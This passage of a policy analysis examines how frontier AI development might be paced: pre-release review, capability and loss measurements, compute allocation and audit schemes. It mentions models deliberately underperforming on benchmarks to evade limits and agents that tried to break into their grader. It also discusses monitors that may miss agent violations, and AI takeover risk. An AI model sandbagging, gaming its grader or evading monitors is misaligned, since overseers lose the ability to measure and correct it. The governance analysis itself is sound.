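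Progress slows most if the review covers training and internal use. If a company could not start training its next model until the last one had passed, the cycle would grow from 90 to 135 days and progress would fall by a third, to about 9.3 points a year. A ban on internal use alone would have a smaller effect, because researchers could continue with the older model. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the setback depends on how much the new model would help. It would be 7.5 days if the model would speed up their work by 20%, and 22.5 days if it would double their speed. Approval would therefore slow progress more as AI does more of the research, provided that the law covers internal use.

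### What review does to a close race

A review of fixed length does not remove the reward for releasing first. If company A submits its model ten days before company B and both pass, A still releases ten days earlier, so the companies race to submit first.

It does make careless work less attractive, though. Suppose A can submit 20 days sooner by skipping some safety work, and a failed review delays it by 105 days (60 for repairs and 45 for the second review). Skipping the work then saves time on average only if it raises the chance of failure by less than about 19 percentage points (20 divided by 105). B faces the same delay if it fails, so A has less reason to fear that B will gain by skipping safety work. This assumes that the testers would notice the missing work. If they wouldn't, A could save the 20 days without raising its chance of failing the review.

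The agency could remove more of the reward for speed by announcing its decisions on fixed dates, say once a quarter. Companies that submitted in the same quarter would then release on the same day, and a lead of two or three weeks would often give no advantage. But companies would rush to submit before each cut-off date, and a useful model that just missed one would wait months. Neither Anthropic's framework nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes fixed release dates.

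Review would also widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. If a company now takes 30 days to release a finished model, a further 45 days would increase the gap from about 1.2 index points to 2.9. If AI-led research made progress five times as fast, the extra 45 days would add 8.6 points. Legislators and voters would judge the technology by a much weaker version of it, while the company used the strongest version to build the next one.

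Some companies might stop submitting their best models. If a model is worth more to its developer for internal research than as a product, requiring approval before release gives the developer another reason to keep it private. This is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to cover internal use, although the government would then need a way to know which models a company has.

### Delay to defenders, weak tests and political misuse

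Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits, including its help to people who defend against attacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. If attackers get a comparable Chinese model about seven months after the American release, a 45-day review takes about a fifth of the time defenders have to fix such flaws.

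The obvious remedy is to let vetted defenders use a model during its review. A bill such as Hawley-Blumenthal, which counts any access outside the company as a release, would need an explicit exception to allow this. Each additional user adds another route for theft, but an exception still seems better than making hospitals and power companies wait with everyone else.

Weak tests are harder to remedy. A model can behave well during 45 days of testing and badly in a situation nobody tried, and an official certificate might make customers less careful. Amodei himself cites the economic argument that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not exist yet. But companies already use similar tests to decide whether to release models, and they have a financial interest in the result. An outside tester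 with the same imperfect tools would at least not have that interest. The weakness of the tests is a reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, and a reason to include a power to withdraw models after release, as Anthropic's framework does.

The most serious objection in 2026 is that a government able to block any frontier model could misuse that power politically, to punish a company it dislikes or to extract favours. The June ban on foreign access to Claude Fable 5, days after government agencies had reportedly approved it, showed how abruptly officials can act. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration about its unpredictable oversight of new models and opaque standards for judging them (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

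Anthropic suggests several protections against favouritism. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, or it might have to ask a court for every penalty. These protections would also weaken the agency. If it may not use its own judgement, it depends on evaluators whom the companies hire. Anthropic therefore proposes that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, at least when the stakes are high.

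Ordinary court review is also too slow for this industry. If a company wins its case after six months, several rivals will already have better models. Anthropic's proposal for emergency orders that lapse unless a court soon upholds them seems the best compromise, since the agency could stop a dangerous model immediately but could not hold it back indefinitely without evidence.

Companies can face arbitrary decisions even without an approval law. The White House imposed the June ban under powers it already had. A law with published standards and fast appeals could make such decisions more predictable, but it would have to bar officials from blocking a model for safety reasons outside the new process. Otherwise, companies would face both the new reviews and the existing risk of a sudden ban.

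## How the pace of development can be measured

A law that limits the pace of AI development needs a way to measure that pace, whereas a mandatory 45-day review only requires counting days. Close rivals are more willing to hold back when they can see each other doing so, so outsiders have to be able to check the measurement. It should also be hard for companies to change the measurement without changing the actual pace.

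A limit also reverses the usual incentive to cheat. Companies now want high test scores because these attract customers, but a company close to a limit would want its models to look less capable than they are. Keeping the test questions secret prevents a company from training on them, but it does not stop a model from giving wrong answers on purpose.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a large body of text that the model did not see in training, and perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that average. Lower values of both mean that the model predicts the text better.

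Suppose a text has four tokens:

| Probability the model gave to the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| **Average loss** | **1.15** |

The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from three equally likely options. If more training raises the last probability from 10% to 20%, the average loss falls to 0.98 and the perplexity to about 2.7.

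In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry pace itself with "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

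OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If the losses use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%, and would be about 50% in the range Pachocki gives. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

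Loss has two advantages over the compute thresholds in existing laws. It falls when a company finds a more efficient training method, even if it uses no more compute. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning turns the model into a capable agent, so a limit could take effect before internal deployment. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

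### The problems Pachocki named

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: loss is hard to compare across companies, it is not tied to tests that could guide action, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown.

Loss has a floor because even an ideal model could not predict text perfectly. If the floor on OpenAI's data were 0.60, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the loss that better models could still eliminate. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 13%. Without knowing the floor, a government choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 would not know how large a step it was allowing.

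Losses are hard to compare across companies, partly because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 250. One divides the passage into 250 tokens, for a loss of 1.00 per token, and the other into 200 tokens, for a loss of 1.25. A company could therefore raise its loss per token, and so move away from a limit, by using longer tokens. Measuring loss per character removes this difference, since both models then score 0.25.

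Companies also test on different texts, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. Even a single company's trend can be hard to interpret. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

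### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so only the slope of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's.

His first objection is that loss does not register the gains from reinforcement learning. The summary gives these examples, with capability scores from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

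| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 but stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Caputo had warned in early 2025 that rules built around pretraining would weaken as companies found other ways to improve their models.

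Kaplan also objects that a company can change its loss through how it organises training or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to output the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, they might have to read the training code and data, or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick. For example, a company could have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which might change its loss.

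The third drawback is that companies could respond to a limit by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, including cheating, and the agents in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident tried to break into their grader. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's reply that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They could then advance quickly once the limit rose.

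These objections rule out loss as the only measure. Loss would not have captured most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, when pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But pretraining has improved quickly again in 2026, so a limit on loss would restrict more now than it would have then. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as one part of a larger system, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki did not say who that would be.

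### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI measures the finished model, so it includes gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

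| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The index can compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and X has a difficulty of 140. Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability is also 140. It scores 20% on Y, so Y's difficulty is about 154. Model B has not been tested on X but scores 50% on Y, so its capability is about 154. In practice, Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with the uncertainty in each.

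A company can inflate its score by training for the benchmarks, but under a limit it would want to lower its score instead. To appear ten points weaker, a model at 150 would have to score 39% instead of 59% on WeirdML, failing about a third of the tasks it could do. At 14 points a year, that would hide more than eight months of progress. The model would have to underperform consistently on many benchmarks, or the results would look odd. A company could also give testers a weaker version of the model or less computing time per task. Evaluators who run the model themselves and can train it further would have a better chance of noticing.

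The index also needs benchmarks that are hard enough. Under the formula, a model with a score of 174, the record Claude Fable 5.2 set in November, should get 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. Scores this high leave little room to measure how much better the next model is. Other tests have the same problem. Anthropic reported in June that METR had found Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

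High benchmark scores do not guarantee useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models on the organisation's real tasks. None of them, including the two that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so going from 140 to 150 may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 160 to 170. The date and size of an acceleration can therefore depend on the scale. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024, but a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October.

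The problem is smaller for a fixed ceiling than for a limit on the rate of improvement. A rule that no model may score above 180 only requires the index to rank models correctly near 180, while a rule that models may improve by at most seven points a year also requires each point to mean the same amount of progress.

### What Anthropic measures inside the company

Loss and benchmark scores describe models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that instead describe how a company works: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people and programs oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute.

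Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. The share in February was under 1%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic obtained these figures. The company drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. Separate instances of Claude then rated each task on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). No measured work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration with AI.

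Anthropic's own model, Claude, did both the investigation and the rating. This makes frequent measurement easier, but Claude might misunderstand the work or overrate AI's contribution, and Anthropic controls the model. The result also depends on how the company defines a task. If AI leads 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks, and the company splits ten of the others into five smaller tasks each, AI's share falls to 19% even though the work hasn't changed.

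Even an accurate estimate of the share of research work done by AI does not measure the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also sped up the collaborative work, the gain could be much larger. A rising share is better used as a warning that people are becoming less involved.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. A monitoring program checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about 0.002%. Another program examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses violations. To tell which, outsiders would have to plant known violations and see how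 many the monitor catches.

Anthropic measured its compute allocation over one week, 13 to 20 July. A single week may be unusual, for instance if a large training run has just ended. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety research's share of compute does not represent the whole safety effort.

The measured allocation of compute also depends heavily on how work is labelled. Suppose a company spends 60% of its compute on improving capabilities and 10% on safety. If it reclassifies a third of the capability work as safety research, the figures become 40% and 30%. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability work than exclude work that speeds up AI. That makes relabelling harder, though it could discourage safety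 research that resembles capability research.

Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. Until they do, the public depends on the company's own measurements.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's study of whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on it between August and October 2026. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

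The published part of the evidence is mainly about AECI, an internal index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference note about the organisation of that name, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR compared the growth in AECI scores since October 2025 with earlier growth.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

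The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a steady trend with one jump at Claude Mythos, but that adding recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

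METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the case for METR's conclusion. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

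Because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust only Anthropic's. The redactions may be justified, since details of a successful training method could help rivals go faster. Letting evaluators at several organisations see the same confidential data and publish separate conclusions could reduce this conflict between confidentiality and public scrutiny. Agreement among them would be more convincing than one group's verdict, although each extra group adds some risk of a leak.

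### When a threshold depends on a disputed number

The uncertainty already affects Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses this threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

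In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thought the early warning threshold might already have been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. In its filing for investors, Anthropic said only that it might do so imminently.

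No available method can reliably distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. If a company must halt its work when the factor exceeds 2, it will favour whichever analysis gives the lower number. A law could instead require precautions once an independent evaluator finds it reasonably likely that the factor exceeds 2. Some precautions would then start too early, but companies would no longer benefit from keeping the estimate just below 2.

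A rule based on a doubling of pace would also have to specify whether it measures overall progress, algorithmic progress or research labour, because the same acceleration gives a different factor for each. Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Suppose half of all progress comes from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

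Cotra's own rough estimate of the increase in labour is tenfold, since new ideas also become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelvefold, but such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it learned little about the overall risk from a staff survey, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing, and because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

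### Using several measures together

Kaplan's alternative is to track several measures at once: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. A combination is harder to game than a single measure. If a company moved work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, for example, its benchmark scores would reveal progress that a steady loss would hide. But someone has to decide what happens when the measures disagree. A rule that applies as soon as any one measure crosses its limit would be the hardest to evade but would cause the most false alarms.

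| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | What companies must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Progress in pretraining, including more efficient methods | Gains from reinforcement learning; specific dangerous abilities | Loss on a shared text; training code and data for auditors |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmark performance, whatever the training method | Work that is hard to score; abilities a model hides | Access to the best internal models, with enough computing time |
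| Share of research led by AI | How far automation has progressed | How much faster research becomes | Work records and task definitions |
| Oversight of agents | How often monitors intervene and people review | Misbehaviour that monitors overlook; the pace itself | Monitoring logs and results of planted tests |
| Compute allocation | Resources for improving capabilities | How productively researchers use them | Chip use by project, with definitions |
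| Assessment of research acceleration | Changes in pace and their likely causes | A precise factor; progress on poorly defined tasks | Internal scores, compute and staffing data, and interviews |

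## How a limit on pace would work

A law that slows AI development has to limit something that companies control and outsiders can check. *How to pace the US frontier*, released in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using new models for AI research, and a cap on risk.

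The group calls these proposals tentative. It would begin with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and gradually move to rules that are harder to run but work better. It thinks the American government could begin almost immediately. The practical work may be possible that soon, but no existing statute clearly gives the government the power to do this.

### A temporary pause

During a pause, no company may improve its most capable models, including those it uses only internally. The simplest way to enforce this is to make companies use their compute only for external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, and leave any remaining chips idle. If the penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient to catch violations, but the group would prefer auditors with extensive access.

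This rule would pause frontier training, but companies could prepare for the pause. A company that generated a large stock of training data beforehand could begin training on it the day the pause ended. Its engineers could also spend the pause finding ways to run models on fewer chips. A 90-day pause would therefore probably delay progress by less than 90 days.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) instead wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

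### Minimum shares of compute

The second option lets training resume but leaves little compute for it. Each company must use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research, and must publish the code and results of that research. Auditors inside the company check these percentages.

The publication rule exists because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that did capability research with its safety compute would use up its own compute and give the benefit to its rivals. But publication also gives companies a reason to keep their best code out of safety experiments, which makes the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities. Companies could keep some approved details secret from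 the start, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. The minimum would rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress.

A company could evade the 70% minimum by cooperating with a customer. Suppose a contractor pays to have the company's model attempt a million programming tasks, grades the attempts and sells the graded results back. The chips would count as serving a customer while producing data to train the company's next model. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

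A company with a million chips would have to use at least 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for safety research, leaving at most 50,000 for capabilities. The group assumes that this safety research also helps capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would, so the company would have the equivalent of 100,000 chips, or 10% of its compute, working on capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of an unrestricted company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities. Going from 66% to 10% is a cut of about 85%.

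An 85% cut in compute would slow progress by less than 85%, because a company would drop its least promising experiments first and its researchers would keep thinking. In the simple model from the previous section, where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of compute if labour stays the same. The cut would therefore reduce the rate of discovery to 39% of its former level. However, AI labour also runs on chips, so if AI did all the research, the cut would shrink labour and experiments together, and the rate would fall to 15%. A compute limit should therefore have a larger proportional effect as AI takes over more of the research.

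A limit set as a fixed percentage also loosens as companies buy chips. According to ronbodkin (2026) in *AI Takeoff*, the AI Futures model assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a million chips become 2.8 million after a year, and the 10% share exceeds the original 660,000 chips in less than two years. The AI Futures Project also wants the government to measure capabilities, for instance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the minimums.

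A similar policy would put a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027. Dean and Larsen estimate that it would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI-led research rapidly accelerates, by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up a more durable system.

The starting point of that forecast is very uncertain. Without pacing, the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work is July 2027. ronbodkin adapts the same model and gets February 2029, mainly by assuming that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result has real value. This 19-month difference is larger than the effect of the cap.

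### Keeping new models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project's third option limits which models a company may use to build the next one. A company could sell a new model as soon as it was finished, but for nine months its researchers would have to use older models to write code or plan experiments. Auditors would look at what the models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work, unless companies abused them.

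At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the capabilities index, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind a new one. If progress became five times as fast, the gap would be about 52 points. The rule therefore has the largest effect when AI is advancing fastest, and someone who doubts that AI will speed up research can expect to give up little by accepting it. In the group's modelling, companies progress faster under the rule than under the compute minimums when capability is low, and more slowly when it is high.

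Pre-release approval widens the gap between internal and public models. This option also reverses that effect, because customers could use a new model months before the company's own researchers could. However, an outside firm could get around the rule by doing AI research with the new model and passing the results back to the company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that a company could use a rival's public model for AI research. It could also give an old model better tools, which a rule based on training date would not prevent.

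The speed limit in Amodei's November essay is a shorter version of this idea. Companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen that period substantially. Amodei points out that AI has long helped companies with routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, and that full recursive self-improvement is at the other end of a broad spectrum. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two. Parekh notes that the rule would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

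The word "significantly" needs a careful definition. A company could make five improvements of two index points each and argue that none was significant, although together they added ten points. Legislators could close this loophole by comparing each model with the newest one that has completed its wait.

Lifland models the effect on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about 2 months. It delays AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, longer than the wait itself because each new generation has to wait again. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The company's six-week pretraining delay would add only two or three days because research continues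 in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

In August the AI Futures Project recommended choosing either the compute minimums or the nine-month rule. By November some of its researchers preferred both. The LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap on capability compute as equal to or slightly better than a waiting rule, but prefers combining them. The cap slows development immediately, while the waiting rule has more effect later. If one proves much easier to pass, the post recommends pushing for that one.

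### A cap on assessed risk

The options so far limit speed to reduce danger. The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits assessed risk instead, so a company may go as fast as it likes while its risk stays below a maximum. Several independent assessors, each with employee-level access, estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period will cause a catastrophe. The government combines their estimates into a weighted average, using the same weights for every company.

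The group's example limits each company to about a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. Like Gan's model, the group assumes that a transition at full speed would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk. It guesses that a good risk-based system could lower that risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%, close to that figure.

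A maximum on monthly risk does not limit the total risk. If the transition took 30 months and all three companies stayed at 1% a month, the total risk would be about 60%. A slower transition is safer only if the monthly risk falls by enough to make up for the extra months, so a law would also need to limit the total.

One per cent is also very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this but thinks that even 1% could be extremely difficult to achieve.

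A cap on assessed risk would give companies a reason to choose safer methods as well as slower ones. A company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing a misaligned model from internal use, or by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. Neither would count toward meeting a compute cap. But the modelled effect of the risk cap depends almost entirely on the assessors, and a company could evade it by persuading them that its models are safer than they are.

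In August the group considered this the ideal system if governments had time to prepare it. Westover (2026) argues against it on the same blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might continue as before with official approval. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

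The same criticism applies to Amodei's pacing principle, which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Lifland prefers compute caps for this reason, but still wants the government to have the power to block models, since otherwise it would have to trust the companies' own judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, Amodei writes that even companies that pass their assessments should remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care.

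### How to count a company's compute

As Lifland notes, almost all of these limits depend on verified accounts of what a company does with its chips. An auditor who checks that no new model is doing AI research, for example, learns little if the company has a data centre the auditor does not know about.

Dean and Larsen describe how to produce them:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the user, type of chip, hours, and model or data involved. It also records whether the output feeds into training and which other jobs or agents the job started.
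2. **Weighting.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.
3. **Classification.** AI and human reviewers divide the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates how many chips are idle, including spares and racks that it has not yet switched on.
4. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability work. An independent auditor verifies the report.

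Weighting chip hours by computing power matters because companies own chips of different ages. Suppose a fifth of a company's chips are three times as fast as the rest, and it uses them for all its capability research and nothing else. Capability research then takes 20% of the company's chip hours but 43% of its computing power.

The published project descriptions make it risky for a company to mislabel work. If a company hid capability research in 10% of the compute that it reported as harmless, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If it hid 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report, but 95% across five reports over ten weeks. Readers would still have to recognise the project for what it is, which a vague description could prevent.

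Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might report before and after slowing down:

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together fall from 66% to 20%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of a real company.

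Dean and Larsen do not trust the basic method when companies are trying to cheat, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error around 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 20% might be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. But a company that reports the 5% in the August proposal might be using 11%, more than twice its allowance. Very tight limits therefore require much more accurate accounting than moderate ones.

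Dean and Larsen worry most about research done on computers outside the audited company and capability work recorded under another label. Both can happen without anyone deciding to lie, because staff under pressure will tend to choose the more convenient category. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later into financial reports, where a false statement has more serious consequences. A chief executive who could be held personally liable would also have a reason to check the company's numbers.

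### What counts as capability work

Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of "capabilities activities". Restricting these activities must substantially slow AI progress, the restriction must still work when companies rearrange or rename their projects, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a project.

A definition that counted everything an AI company does would pass all three tests, but it would discourage companies from doing safety research and from selling access to their models. Selling access spreads power and lets outsiders learn what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude some activities, including narrow safety work and narrow product development, though they suggest removing those two exceptions if they cause too many disputes. They would also ignore activities that use very little compute, because misclassifying them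 hardly changes the total.

The difficult projects are those that serve two purposes:

- **Making models cheaper to run** lowers prices for customers. It also lets a company get more reinforcement learning out of the same chips.
- **Training models to follow instructions** makes them easier to control and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety research and then helped to make chatbots commercially successful.
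- **Testing for dangerous abilities** protects the public, but the results can also show a company what to train next.
- **Serving customers** looks harmless until the company trains on the conversations.

Dean and Larsen would count work toward the limit if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This makes the rule harder to evade, but a company at its limit would have to choose between a new safety technique and a new coding technique, and might well choose the coding technique. The separate minimum for published safety research partly solves this problem, because a company cannot spend that compute on anything else.

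### Which companies each option favours

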